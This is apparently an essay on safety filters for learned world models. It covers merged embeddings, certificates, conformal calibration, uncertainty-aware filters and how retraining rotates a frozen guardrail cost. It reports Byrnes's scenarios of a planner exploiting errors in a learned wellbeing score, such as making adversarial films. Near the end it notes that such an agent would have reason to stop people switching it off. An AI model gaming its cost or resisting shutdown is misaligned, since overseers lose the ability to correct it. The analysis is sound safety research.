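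The differences that make a state dangerous often show up only after unusual actions. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) points out that prediction doesn't require an embedding to distinguish two states if their consequences differ only under actions missing from the training data. If no recording shows a robot driving fast past a loose stack of boxes, the training objective does little to make the embedding separate loose stacks from firm ones.

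### What merged states cost a filter

In a navigation experiment, Mootz and colleagues show how many safe actions a calibrated filter blocks when its embedding merges states. A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with one randomly placed block. The encoders receive two successive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images show where the block is. An action counts as a hazard if it, or the braking that follows, brings the ball into contact with the block or a wall.

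To test whether an embedding retains information about the block, they generated 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in a pair had the same ball and the same action, and only the block's position determined whether the action was a hazard. In the world model's embedding, the distance between the two scenes of a pair was typically about 1/100,000 of the distance between scenes from different pairs. The encoder had effectively merged them, although its input images clearly differed.

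All three filters in the table have thresholds calibrated to let through 2 per cent of hazards. The numbers are percentages.

| | Classifier on the world model's embedding | Labels added to the world model's loss | Separate encoder trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (safe actions in a cell with a hazard) | 96–97 | 94–96 | 44–46 |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0 | 10 | 86 |
| Safe actions blocked | 30.2 | 31.8 | 16.1 |
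| Block hazards let through | 15.3 | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| Goals the planner reached | 39 | 32 | 72 |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 37 per cent of its runs ended against a wall and 11 per cent against the block. The separate encoder reduced these to 6 and 1 per cent.

Each filter met the 2 per cent limit, to within sampling error, but the limit is an average over all hazards, and the block causes only a small part of them. The ball's position is enough to predict most wall contacts, so a filter that cannot detect the block can satisfy its guarantee and still miss nearly one in six of the collisions that the block causes. A warehouse filter calibrated on every kind of collision could miss collisions with people in the same way if most recorded collisions were with shelves.

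This is one maze and one world model, and each of the two world-model embeddings comes from a single training run.

### Why a certificate on the embedding can be empty

Some filters come with a proof instead of a statistical limit. The proof uses a barrier function $\varphi$, which takes the embedding as input and is positive in the safe region, and shows that the controller never lets it fall below zero. Because the proof is about embeddings, it doesn't by itself guarantee that the physical system stays safe. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their own filter, noting that even a perfect solution assures only that the robot will try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) gives conditions under which such a proof carries over to the physical system, including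 a margin for errors in the latent model.

A small model error isn't enough, though. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) describe a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 metres either side of the centre. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but drops the cart's position. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is, so dropping the position doesn't make the next embedding harder to predict. They started two runs with the pole in the same position, one with the cart at rest in the centre and the other with the cart 1.5 metres out and moving at half a metre per second. The embeddings and prediction errors were the same throughout, but one cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the other left the opposite end after 1.8. An alarm that receives only embeddings and actions gets the same inputs in both runs,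 so it can't distinguish them however long its memory is.

They prove that no certificate exists for a system whose hidden quantity leaves no trace in the embedding, grows by itself and can reduce safety without limit. If the hidden quantity dies away instead, a certificate may survive with a margin. Let $h(x)$ be the true safety of a state, negative when it is unsafe, and choose for each embedding $z$ a reference state $x_z$ at which $\varphi(z) \le h(x_z)$. The fiber defect is the furthest that true safety can fall below the reference among the reachable states that share the embedding:

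$$D(z) = \sup_{x:\ \mathrm{Enc}(x) = z} \bigl(h(x_z) - h(x)\bigr), \qquad h(x) \ge \varphi(z) - D(z).$$

In the worked example, the embedding stays at 0.5, the barrier is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and true safety is 0.5 minus half of a hidden quantity $q$. With $q = 0$ as the reference and $q$ never above 0.8, the defect is 0.4 and the guaranteed safety is 0.1. If $q$ decays more slowly, it can settle at 2. True safety is then −0.5, even though the barrier is still 0.5 and the model error is still exactly zero.

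Mootz and colleagues also trained 60 small encoders for the cart, half of them with an extra loss term requiring that a linear readout recover the cart's position. With the extra term, the readout's average error was 0.6 centimetres instead of 13.9, and the median estimated defect was 0.03 instead of 0.80. A usable safe region remained for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra term and for none of the 29 others that they could test. The latent model's error did not identify the better encoders, and was on average slightly larger for them. All 59 of these encoders kept the cart on the track, so the extra term affected what an engineer could certify, not how the carts behaved. The encoders also received the true physical state as input, which makes the problem easier than it is with images.

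### Putting the missing fact back

The obvious remedy for a fact that the camera can't record is another sensor. The wax study found a partial substitute by training a world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, as did the filter with both cameras, but it intervened earlier and at much more variable temperatures. The colour images held almost no information about the temperature, and the model seems to have learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating without being able to tell when the wax was hot.

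Calibrating a filter's threshold cannot supply information that the embedding lacks. On the pouring task, the researchers set each filter's threshold from 50 recorded spills, aiming to let through 12 per cent of spills. With a full bottle, both filters allowed the pour in 14 per cent of runs. With an empty bottle, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60 per cent of the harmless pours, while the colour-only filter allowed 18 per cent. The colour-only filter could not tell a full bottle from an empty one, so it limited spills by refusing most pours, including harmless ones.

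When the camera records the relevant fact, extra training can make the encoder keep it. LeCun suggests adding outputs that must predict variables known to matter, but the evidence for this is mixed. The position readout worked well for the cart. In the maze, adding the safety labels to the world model's loss barely changed anything, and the planner reached fewer goals than with a classifier added afterwards. The extra loss term had a weight of 10 for the cart and 1 for the maze, and the maze encoder had to find the block in 64-by-64-pixel images. Either difference could explain the gap, and nobody has yet varied them separately.

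An extra loss term can also make the embedding lose other information. In experiments by Levy and colleagues, a loss that required the encoder to retain one part of the scene also strengthened the encoding of facts predictively linked to that part and weakened the encoding of competing facts. A designer who adds a term for the distance to people would need to check whether the embedding still retains, for example, the height of the load.

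Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, align embeddings with the full measured state. During training, a small network must recover the physical state $s_t$, positions and velocities included, from two successive embeddings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SA}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(z_{t-1}, z_t) - s_t \rVert^2 .$$

They use pairs of embeddings because a single one may not reveal velocity. The model also learns to reconstruct actions, and after training the planner needs only images. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for reaching a goal image. Their figures are averages over three training runs with 50 problems each, and the LeWorldModel figures come from its published results.

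| Task | LeWorldModel | Action reconstruction only | With state alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87 | 94 | 100 |
| Reacher | 86 | 63 | 85 |
| Push-T | 96 | 83 | 98 |
| Cube | 74 | 85 | 87 |

State alignment helped on all four tasks. The gain was largest on Reacher, but even there the aligned model only matched LeWorldModel. Liu and colleagues measured goal-reaching and did not test any guardrail, so the safety benefit is an inference, though a plausible one, because a formula about positions is easier to apply when the embedding is known to encode those positions.

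Reconstructing actions requires the least labeling of these remedies, because it needs only the record of what the robot did. Toso and colleagues train the network to recover a whole sequence of actions from the first and last embeddings. They prove for linear systems that, if the data contain varied enough actions, exact recovery prevents the encoder from dropping anything the actions can influence within the length of the sequence. However, much of what makes a warehouse dangerous is outside the robot's control. The guarantee would cover the robot's own arm but not a person walking up behind the robot. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), which uses action reconstruction to prevent collapse, says it encourages the encoder to keep action-relevant information "while discarding the rest". The maze's world model was trained with the action-reconstruction loss of Toso and colleagues, and its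 embedding still left out the block, which the ball cannot move by pushing.

The other remedies require someone to decide in advance what matters. Zhu and colleagues need the positions of the relevant objects, Liu and colleagues need a measured state, and the wax study needed someone to realise that temperature was the issue. This gives up part of the benefit of self-supervised learning, which was attractive because nobody would have to list the variables. In the wax study's terms, a hidden temperature is a known unknown in a classical controller, which includes it in the equations and estimates its error, but it can be an unknown unknown in a learned embedding, which may not represent it at all.

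The separate encoder in the maze required less of its designers. Mootz and colleagues labelled only whether each action ended in contact, and the encoder learned from those labels to represent the block's position. A designer who can recognise a harm when it happens may not have to list its causes, if the recordings include enough cases of it and the sensors record whatever brings it about. A simulator can supply the cases for collisions. For LeCun's empathy guardrail, people would have to label when someone has been hurt or distressed, and the training data would have to include cases where robots caused that harm or distress.

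## Does a cost fitted to examples hold when the planner optimises against it?

Suppose a company collected thousands of labels for hurt and distress and trained a network that reproduced them well. The planner would then search for the actions that the network scores best. Steven Byrnes argued in his 2023 critique of LeCun's paper that this search would find the network's mistakes.

### A frozen score for human wellbeing

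LeCun's paper covers the social drives in a few sentence fragments, so Byrnes had to guess at an implementation. In his version, a robot with a camera and a microphone records some early video, perhaps while moving at random. Paid workers rate the frames on five criteria from LeCun's description, four that raise the score and one that lowers it. A network learns to predict a frame's weighted average rating. The designers freeze this network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, and install it in the intrinsic cost alongside drives such as pain and curiosity.

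Even a network that reproduced the ratings perfectly could reward a terrible outcome. Byrnes again gives the example of people strapped down on heroin drips, who keep praising and thanking the agent in their delirium. Praise and thanks are much of what the workers rated highly. He says the agent might never come to want this, just as he isn't trying to get heroin himself, but he thinks some failure of this general kind is likely.

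The drug case is about what the ratings leave out. Byrnes also worries about inputs unlike any in the training data, which the design has to handle in two places. The frozen score has to work on scenes nobody rated, and the critic has to forecast the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried.

For the score, he imagines an agent that finds films of happy people rewarding because they trigger the score as real people do. It starts making its own films. While trying out settings in a video editor, it finds that an odd texture gives an abnormally high score. Such a texture is an adversarial example, an input that a search has tuned until a network gets it wrong. Usually an outside attacker does the tuning, but here the agent does it to a network inside itself.

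For the critic, he imagines an agent that can invent new technology, whose options could therefore change the world more than anything in history. The critic has no experience of such options and will probably rate a few of them far too highly. An agent that brainstorms widely and keeps the highest-rated idea will tend to keep one of those. A human observer would say the plan exploits an error in the critic, but the agent's own scores don't distinguish it from a brilliant idea.

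In both cases, let $C(a)$ be the cost that people meant to give a plan $a$, and $e(a)$ the network's error. The planner picks

$$a^\star = \arg\min_a \bigl[\,C(a) + e(a)\,\bigr].$$

The agent can choose a plan because $C$ is low or because the error $e$ is very negative. The more plans it considers, the more likely it is to find one with a large negative error.

Byrnes doubts that engineers could patch such a failure, even if they could reproduce it on their own computers, because nobody knows how to make networks robust to adversarial inputs far from their training data. He mentions two possible solutions. With good enough tools for interpreting the critic, engineers could check directly what it rates highly. The cost could also penalise unfamiliar plans.

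### Better embeddings and an altruism controller

Several readers thought Byrnes had made the score too crude. One suggested training a model on every available video of realistic body language and then asking it how a person would feel in a given situation. Byrnes answered that a model that predicts the next video frame can't answer questions. Another commenter suggested a more workable version, training a small classifier on the video model's embeddings with a modest number of clips labelled with feelings. Byrnes had no objection, since training on unlabelled data first is standard practice and he had assumed the designers would do it, but he doesn't think the hard problem lies there.

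This proposal addresses the shortage of labels and probably helps the score generalise to new scenes, as the spill labels may have generalised to new bags of sweets. It doesn't change the search. A better score has smaller errors on typical scenes, but the planner also searches atypical ones.

Another reader pointed out that GPT-4 seemed to have picked up some human moral reasoning from text. Byrnes knew of no method for deriving a plausible copy of the human drives from text or films made by people. He guessed that the drives would fit into hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but nobody knows what those lines are.

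Roman Leventov's reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to LeCun's hierarchical design. One is an "Altruism Controller", a module that keeps statistics on how much of a plan's appeal comes from the social drives and how much from the agent's own needs, such as power and resources. The normal shares depend on the situation. A plan for a hand movement is mostly about saving energy, whereas the appeal of a plan for the whole day should come mostly from people being happy at the end of it. If a day's plan depends unusually heavily on battery charge, the module triggers a new round of planning or reconfigures the actor.

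The controller addresses another of Byrnes's worries, that an agent with both selfish and social drives will be torn between them and that the selfish ones may win. It would not help with the films, because the controller would treat a plan with a falsely high social score as strongly social and not flag it.

Leventov also proposes extra critic components, trained to judge whether a plan respects ethics, epistemology, psychology and other disciplines as people practise them. He acknowledges that people disagree about these disciplines, that the work would take something like a Manhattan Project, and that he isn't sure a network can learn an abstract discipline by imitation. Byrnes replied that even if only one opinionated person's judgement mattered, he would have no idea what code to write. Leventov responded in a further post, where he suggests training the agent on the outputs of an "exemplary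 actor" built from a language model. Fooling several critics at once is harder than fooling one, but critics trained on similar data may well make similar mistakes.

Leventov doesn't claim that any of this is provably safe, and points out that the practical alternatives aren't either. He also argues that people have the same weakness, since social media, cults and pornography exploit drives that evolved before they existed. He thinks the remedy for both people and AI systems has to come partly from institutions and incentives.

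### The lowest of 1,000 scores

Searching over more plans can lower the best learned score without lowering the true cost. Suppose a planner draws 1,000 plans, all with a true cost of 5, and a learned score estimates each cost with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A plan picked at random scores 5 on average. But the smallest of 1,000 such errors is about −3.2 on average, so the best-scoring plan gets about 1.8. With a million plans, the best score would be about 0.1, but the chosen plan's true cost would still be 5.

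Current planners on learned embeddings show this effect. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often planners exploit errors in publicly released world models. On both tasks, the plan's predicted cost keeps falling during the cross-entropy search, while its true cost levels off or rises. In one comparison, between 7 and 52 per cent of the final plans counted as adversarial. Clipping the actions reduced this to between 1 and 37 per cent.

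*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that the planner can find an action sequence with a lower predicted cost than those in the training data just because the model is wrong about it. A low predicted cost is therefore weak evidence that a plan will reach the goal. The method adds a second test, which decodes a physical description of the predicted end state and compares it with the goal. It then moves the actions back into the permitted range. The decoder is also learned and has its own errors, but a plan that misses the goal now has to benefit from errors in both tests to score well.

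In such planners the cost is usually a distance to a goal, so the exploitable errors are mainly in the predictor. Byrnes's films exploit an error in the score itself. Both kinds of error contribute to $e(a)$, and the planner responds to them in the same way.

Conformal calibration, which the latent safety filters use to set their thresholds, doesn't remove this problem. Suppose any plan with a true cost above 4 is unsafe. The designers compare scores with true costs on held-out plans and find that for 95 per cent of them, the true cost is at most 1.64 above the score. They therefore allow only plans that score 2.36 or less, which is 4 minus 1.64.

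All 1,000 plans are unsafe. A plan picked at random has about a 0.4 per cent chance of scoring low enough to pass, far below the permitted 5 per cent. But about four of the 1,000 will pass on average, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest score, so it chooses an unsafe plan that passes in about 98 searches out of 100.

The guarantee never covered the planner's choice, so it has not failed here. Its proof assumes that the new plan is exchangeable with the calibration plans, as a plan picked at random would be. Choosing the plan with the lowest of 1,000 scores breaks that assumption, because low scores are associated with extreme errors.

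Designers could widen the margin to cover all 1,000 plans at once by allowing each plan only a thousandth of the 5 per cent. In the example, the margin would grow from 1.64 to about 3.9, and a harmless plan with a true cost of 1 would usually fail the check. Without assuming a distribution for the errors, the designers would also need at least 19,999 calibration plans instead of 19. Alternatively, they could calibrate on plans the planner has already chosen. A new choice would be exchangeable with the old ones, but only while the planner, the world model and the tasks stay the same. A planner that considers a million plans instead of 1,000 would need a new calibration.

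Similar plans have similar errors, so 1,000 neighbouring plans may amount to only a few dozen independent draws. But the cross-entropy method moves its samples towards whatever has scored well so far, including any region that the model wrongly scores well. JEPA-Shield is exposed to this because it checks hundreds of candidates for each decision. A filter that checks one action at a time is less exposed, as long as the policy proposing the action wasn't trained to get past the filter.

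### Staying where the model has data

Byrnes's idea of a penalty for the unfamiliar has a working counterpart in robotics. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, address a fault in the earlier latent safety filter. They trained a world model on recordings of a simulated car in which the car never entered one of the forbidden regions. When the car was steered into that region in the model's simulation, the model predicted that it would jump back out to somewhere safe. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat the forbidden region as safe.

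Their remedy uses five to ten small networks, each trained from a different random start to predict the next embedding. The networks agree where there is plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. The measure of disagreement, $u$, leaves out randomness that all the networks expect, such as noise in the motion. The new margin is

$$\tilde\ell(z, u) = \min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\bigr\},$$

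where $\ell$ is the failure classifier's margin, $\epsilon$ a threshold and $\kappa$ a positive scale. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, a state with a comfortable margin of 0.8 but a disagreement of 0.7 gets −0.2 and counts as a failure. The safety value is then computed as in the earlier filter, so the robot turns back before it reaches unfamiliar territory.

Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction, calibrating only on familiar recordings because they had, by definition, no unfamiliar examples. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't ensure that the filter will flag an unfamiliar state.

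They compared the filter with an otherwise similar one that ignored uncertainty.

| Measure, in per cent | Ignoring uncertainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe car states judged safe | 30 | 5 |
| Car kept safe from 181 difficult starts | 63 | 82 |
| Simulated arm drops a block while pulling one from a stack | 30 | 20 |
| Real arm topples a Jenga tower | 82 | 8 |

In the Jenga test, the team replayed 50 action sequences that had each toppled the tower. The simulated arm failed in 41 per cent of 1,000 runs with no filter. With the uncertainty-aware filter, 8 per cent of the arm's runs ended without success or failure, up from 1 per cent. Over all safe starts for the car, the two filters did about equally well, at 98 and 97 per cent, so the benefit came from the difficult starts.

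Training against a faulty model also misled the older filter's safety policy. The policy learned by searching for actions with a high predicted safety value, and in unfamiliar situations it chose actions that the world model wrongly rated as safe. On a harder version of the block task, with a task policy that imitated demonstrations, adding this filter raised the failure rate from 58 to 62 per cent, while adding the uncertainty-aware filter lowered it to 31 per cent.

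If even the safety policy's action causes too much disagreement, the system should stop and ask for human help. In one Jenga demonstration, it kept working when the target block had a new colour and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Seo and colleagues caution that the model can still get a familiar transition wrong, and that separate networks may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

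### When the ensemble is confidently wrong

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks had learned from the same recordings, so they made the same mistake, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A third filter, which compares its safety value with the value function's own training target, also missed the change because both came from the same faulty model.

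Cao and Bansal use the actual error instead. At each step, the system has the embedding that the world model predicted a moment earlier, $\hat z_t$, and the one that the encoder computes from the new image, $z_t$. The distance between them shows how wrong the model has just been. The filter turns recent distances into a radius $q$ and evaluates the next prediction by the worst safety value within that radius:

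$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1}\rVert \le q} V(z).$$

Suppose the value at the prediction is 0.4 and falls by 0.2 for each unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 0.5, the filter uses a value of 0.3 and lets the action through. With a radius of 1.5, it uses 0.1, which is below the 0.15 threshold from the simulated arm experiments, so the safety policy takes over.

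An adaptive form of conformal prediction sets the radius, with a target of the true embedding falling outside it in 20 per cent of steps. Each such miss lowers a working error level by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and each hit raises the level by 0.01, which shrinks it. These adjustments balance when one step in five is a miss. The rule does not need exchangeability because it responds to errors as they occur. However, the radius also has a cap that depends on calibration recordings, and the cap does require exchangeability.

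The combined guarantee is loose. With the settings for their real robot arm, misses make up at most 45 per cent of steps in a long run, with a probability of at least 75 per cent. Over 100 steps, which take less than seven seconds, the limit is 62 per cent. The guarantee covers only errors on actions the robot carried out, and does not limit the number of accidents. Cao and Bansal say their method has no formal safety guarantee.

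The test results are stronger than the theorem. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time. In the hardware task, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and a throw failed if the tomato landed outside the bin. The team replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws under three conditions with each of four methods, for 480 runs in total. Under normal conditions, all the methods rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and Seo's method still rescued many, while the other two mostly failed. When the world model's images were ten steps old, the next best method rescued half as many throws as the new filter.

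In a simulated task, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal introduced a mismatch between the model and the world, Seo's filter had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because the arm kept entering states that counted as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's new filter caused fewer stalls and had the highest success rate. Each team reports better overall results for its own method, and no independent group has compared the two yet.

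Because the filter uses the actual prediction error, it can only respond after an error has occurred. The radius starts at its cap, so the filter is cautious at first, but the radius shrinks after a run of accurate predictions. The filter would then allow an action that is catastrophic the first time its outcome is mispredicted.

### A warning from inside the predictor

In *Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids*, Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2026) monitored LeWorldModel for a warning that comes before the first action. LeWorldModel is a small JEPA whose planner minimises the distance to a goal image.

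A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a network layer changes when each input changes a little. The centroid is the sum of its rows. If a layer's outputs are $2x_1$ and $x_1 + 3x_2$, the rows are (2, 0) and (1, 3), and the centroid is (3, 3). If the first output switches off, as parts of a neural network do for some inputs, the centroid becomes (1, 3). The centroid therefore indicates which inputs the layer is responding to, while the embedding gives the layer's output.

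Walker and colleagues tested two tasks, pushing a block into place (Push-T) and finding a way through a door (Two-Room). With goals 25 steps away, planning succeeded in 88.0 per cent of Push-T episodes and 84.4 per cent of Two-Room episodes. At 75 steps, the rates fell to 18.8 and 34.8 per cent. They also measured how well various signals separated failures from successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 75 steps, the best centroid signals scored 0.960 and 0.978, only slightly better than the plan's own predicted distance to the goal, which scored 0.947 and 0.945. This is reassuring for this kind of planner, because predicted distance would be a poor warning of failure if the planner constantly found plans that its cost wrongly scored as good.

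The centroids were more useful as a gate for detecting, before the robot moved, episodes in which the encoder represented the goal correctly but the predictor didn't respond to it. Walker and colleagues set the gate's threshold using only ordinary episodes, without labelled failures. On Push-T, the gate flagged 72 of 250 long-distance episodes, and all 72 failed at their original goals. Giving these episodes a goal 50 steps away raised overall success to 26.4 per cent, compared with 22.8 per cent when the same number of randomly chosen episodes got closer goals. On Two-Room, overall success rose to 48.0 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent.

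They also tried adding the centroid measure to the planner's cost and found no clear gain. They explain that the measure depends on the current observation and is the same for every plan the planner compares. It therefore can't help choose a plan, but the planner also can't search for a plan that scores misleadingly well on it. All the results come from one model family and two tasks, and failure here means not reaching the goal, which isn't the same as doing harm.

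### Agents that look for the unfamiliar

A Jenga robot loses little by avoiding unfamiliar moves, but a more capable agent might lose a great deal. Byrnes sees a "kernel of a promising research direction" in penalties on unfamiliar actions, but he doesn't consider them a plan because he thinks that, in their obvious form, they would cripple the agent's ability to learn new things and do research. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses machines that can predict how reliable their predictions are. LeCun thinks a machine that is unsure of an action's outcome should do the opposite of what Seo's filter does. It should take the action, observe the result and correct its model, much as infants throw toys off a high chair to watch them fall.

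Designers can combine the two by letting a robot explore where accidents do little harm and restricting it once it is in use. Seo and colleagues suggest something similar, using the uncertainty as a reward for collecting new data. This is harder for an agent that has to keep learning while it works among people.

Checking for familiarity also wouldn't protect a frozen wellbeing score. Seo's filter and Cao and Bansal's both monitor the world model's predictions, and a film with an odd texture is easy to predict once the agent has made a few. If the agent keeps learning, the networks will soon agree about such films and the prediction error will be small, while the frozen score will be as wrong about them as before. The robot experiments don't test this case. They support Byrnes's premise that optimisation exploits a learned model's errors, in tasks that last seconds and where the errors are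 mostly about motion. His conclusion that a far more capable agent would end up with strange and dangerous motives still rests on argument, and it depends on how many options such an agent has.

LeCun answers arguments of this kind by saying that safety comes from practice. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes a statement in which he compares worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He says engineers will make AI safe by "a process of iterative refinement", as they did with cars and aircraft. He doesn't claim this will be easy, and he says mistakes may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity.

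The robot results support him in the settings they tested. In Seo's car simulation, the filter that ignored uncertainty did no better than guessing when the training data held only safe runs, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Adding 1,000 random runs, some of which ended in crashes, raised this to 0.97, matching the uncertainty-aware filter. When a Jenga tower falls, someone can rebuild it, add the recording to the training data and retrain.

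Engineers can refine the cost after a failure only if they survive the failure, notice it and can still change the cost. Changing the cost is awkward in a hardwired design. Vendrov's post, *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, describes the configurator as the only way for people to change the agent's motivations, and it can reweight the intrinsic cost but not rewrite it. To correct a bad score, engineers would have to switch the agent off and install a new one. Byrnes's film-maker seems harmless at first, but once it realises that people might want to turn off its film, it has a reason to stop them.

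## What happens to a frozen cost when the encoder is retrained?

Byrnes asked how a cost module that never changes can work on latent variables that keep changing. In the discussion under *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Roman Leventov replied that engineers replace even an "immutable" module between versions, so it also learns, only very slowly, and the world model could learn slowly too. That would give people time to react, but the frozen cost's input would still change. Engineers will also retrain encoders all at once, for example after a camera upgrade or a move to a new building. What the cost computes afterwards depends on which features of the embedding the training objective determines and which vary by chance.

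### Recovery up to a rotation

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, work this out for LeJEPA, the training recipe behind LeWorldModel. Their world has $N$ variables, such as the distance to the nearest person and the robot's speed, which form a vector $w$. An unknown process turns $w$ into an image, and the encoder turns the image into an embedding. They call the whole passage from $w$ to the embedding $h$. Their main theorem needs these conditions:

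- The variables are independent of each other, and so are their changes.
- The distribution of states stays the same over time.
- Each variable changes by a predictable amount plus independent noise.
- Each variable follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all of them drift back towards their averages at the same rate.
- The embedding has as many numbers as the world has variables.

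The last two conditions on the world's motion amount to

$$w' = \rho\, w + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta,$$

where $w'$ is the next state, $\eta$ is fresh noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive states. Training minimises the average of $\lVert h(w') - h(w)\rVert^2$, while SIGReg holds the embedding to a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction.

The theorem says that the loss can't fall below $2(1-\rho)N$, and that an encoder reaches this minimum exactly when

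$$h(w) = Qw,$$

where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a mirror reflection. The embedding then satisfies linear identifiability: it recovers the world's true variables up to a linear map.

The proof works because any nonlinear distortion makes an embedding harder to predict. Let $\rho = 0.9$. If an embedding coordinate is the distance itself, its successive values have a correlation of 0.9, and it adds 0.2 to the loss. If it is the standardised square of the distance, the correlation is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and it adds 0.38. A mixture of the two adds an amount in between, so the best coordinates are linear combinations of the variables. The equal spread in every direction rules out stretching, which leaves only rotations and reflections.

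The conditions matter. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds that meet the first three conditions, only those with bell-shaped variables guarantee linear recovery. If training stops slightly short of the optimum, recovery gets worse gradually. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the loss and its minimum, and $\varepsilon$ the error in the embedding's spread and correlations. Then some $Q$ satisfies

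$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(w) - Qw\rVert^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.018$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 0.12, a typical error of at most 0.35 standard deviations.

Klindt and colleagues study one encoder at a time, but their result extends directly to retraining. If the first training run gives $Q_1 w$ and the second gives $Q_2 w$, the new embedding is the old one multiplied by $R = Q_2 Q_1^\top$. The loss does not favour one $R$ over another.

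### Which costs survive the rotation

Klindt and colleagues also prove that a planner working on the embedding chooses the same actions, at the same cost, as one working on the true variables, provided that $h(w) = Qw$ and the cost gives the same value to a state and every rotated copy of it. Since this holds for any $Q$, retraining does not change the plan.

However, few costs are unchanged by every rotation. Such a cost can depend only on the embedding's length, meaning its distance from the origin. The variables are standardised, so this length measures how unusual a state is overall. A penalty on unusual states would therefore survive retraining, but it would treat an exceptionally empty aisle much like an exceptionally crowded one.

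The distance to a re-encoded goal does qualify, as it did for the two teams' encoders, because

$$\lVert Qz - Qz_g\rVert = \lVert Q(z - z_g)\rVert = \lVert z - z_g\rVert .$$

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) uses this step to show that a planner can't distinguish a task from the same task with the whole scene rotated. The paper is about symmetries of the world, not retraining, but the algebra is the same.

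A guardrail about one particular variable does not qualify. Take the warehouse robot again, with $w$ = (distance, speed), both standardised, so that a distance of −2 means a person much closer than usual. The first encoder happens to give $z = w$. The designer writes the guardrail cost

$$\max(0,\; -1 - z_1),$$

which is zero until the person is more than one standard deviation closer than average. Engineers then retrain the encoder, and the new one gives $z$ = (−speed, distance). This is a quarter turn of the old embedding, so the loss is the same.

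| True state (distance, speed) | Situation | Cost with the first encoder | Cost with the retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | Person very close, ordinary speed | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1.5) | Person far away, high speed | 0 | 0.5 |

The frozen formula now penalises high speed and no longer responds to people. Smaller rotations, such as a short fine-tuning run might produce, gradually weaken its response to people. With the person very close, the cost is 0.73 after a rotation of 30 degrees and 0 after 60.

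As the algebra predicts, the goal distance stays the same after retraining only if the engineers re-encode the goal. Suppose the goal is (1, 0), which represents a person somewhat further away than average and a robot moving at ordinary speed. The squared distance to it from the state (−2, 0) is 9. After retraining, the state's embedding is (0, −2). Re-encoding the goal gives (0, 1), and the squared distance is still 9. If the engineers keep the old goal vector (1, 0), the squared distance is 5. Worse, that vector now represents a slow robot at an average distance from people, and the planner will steer towards that state.

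In a larger embedding, the frozen cost could lose nearly all its relevance. Suppose each of the 192 numbers in a LeWorldModel embedding represented an independent variable and retraining rotated the embedding at random. The coordinate in the cost would typically have a correlation of about 0.07 ($1/\sqrt{192}$) with the variable it used to represent.

The failure would also be hard to notice from the guardrail's behaviour. SIGReg gives every direction the same bell-shaped distribution, so about 16 per cent of ordinary states fall below −1 on the new $z_1$, the same share as on the old one. The guardrail would go off as often as before, but it would catch only about one in six of the situations it was written for.

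### Order and sign

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) also point out in *DSReg* that an unknown rotation can silently break whatever relied on the old coordinates. In their example, a household robot has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one coordinate mixes the positions of the two, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife. They add that mixed coordinates can cause the same trouble for a monitor of a single factor.

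No test of the embedding's distribution can find the rotation, because a bell-shaped cloud with equal spread in every direction looks the same after any rotation. Zheng and colleagues instead use how each part of the observation depends on each coordinate. Suppose that distance affects two observed values and speed affects a third. If one coordinate holds distance and the other holds speed, a table of which coordinate affects which value has three entries. If each coordinate mixes distance and speed, both coordinates affect all three values, and the table has six entries. DSReg looks for the rotation that gives the fewest entries, and it can do this on an encoder that is already trained.

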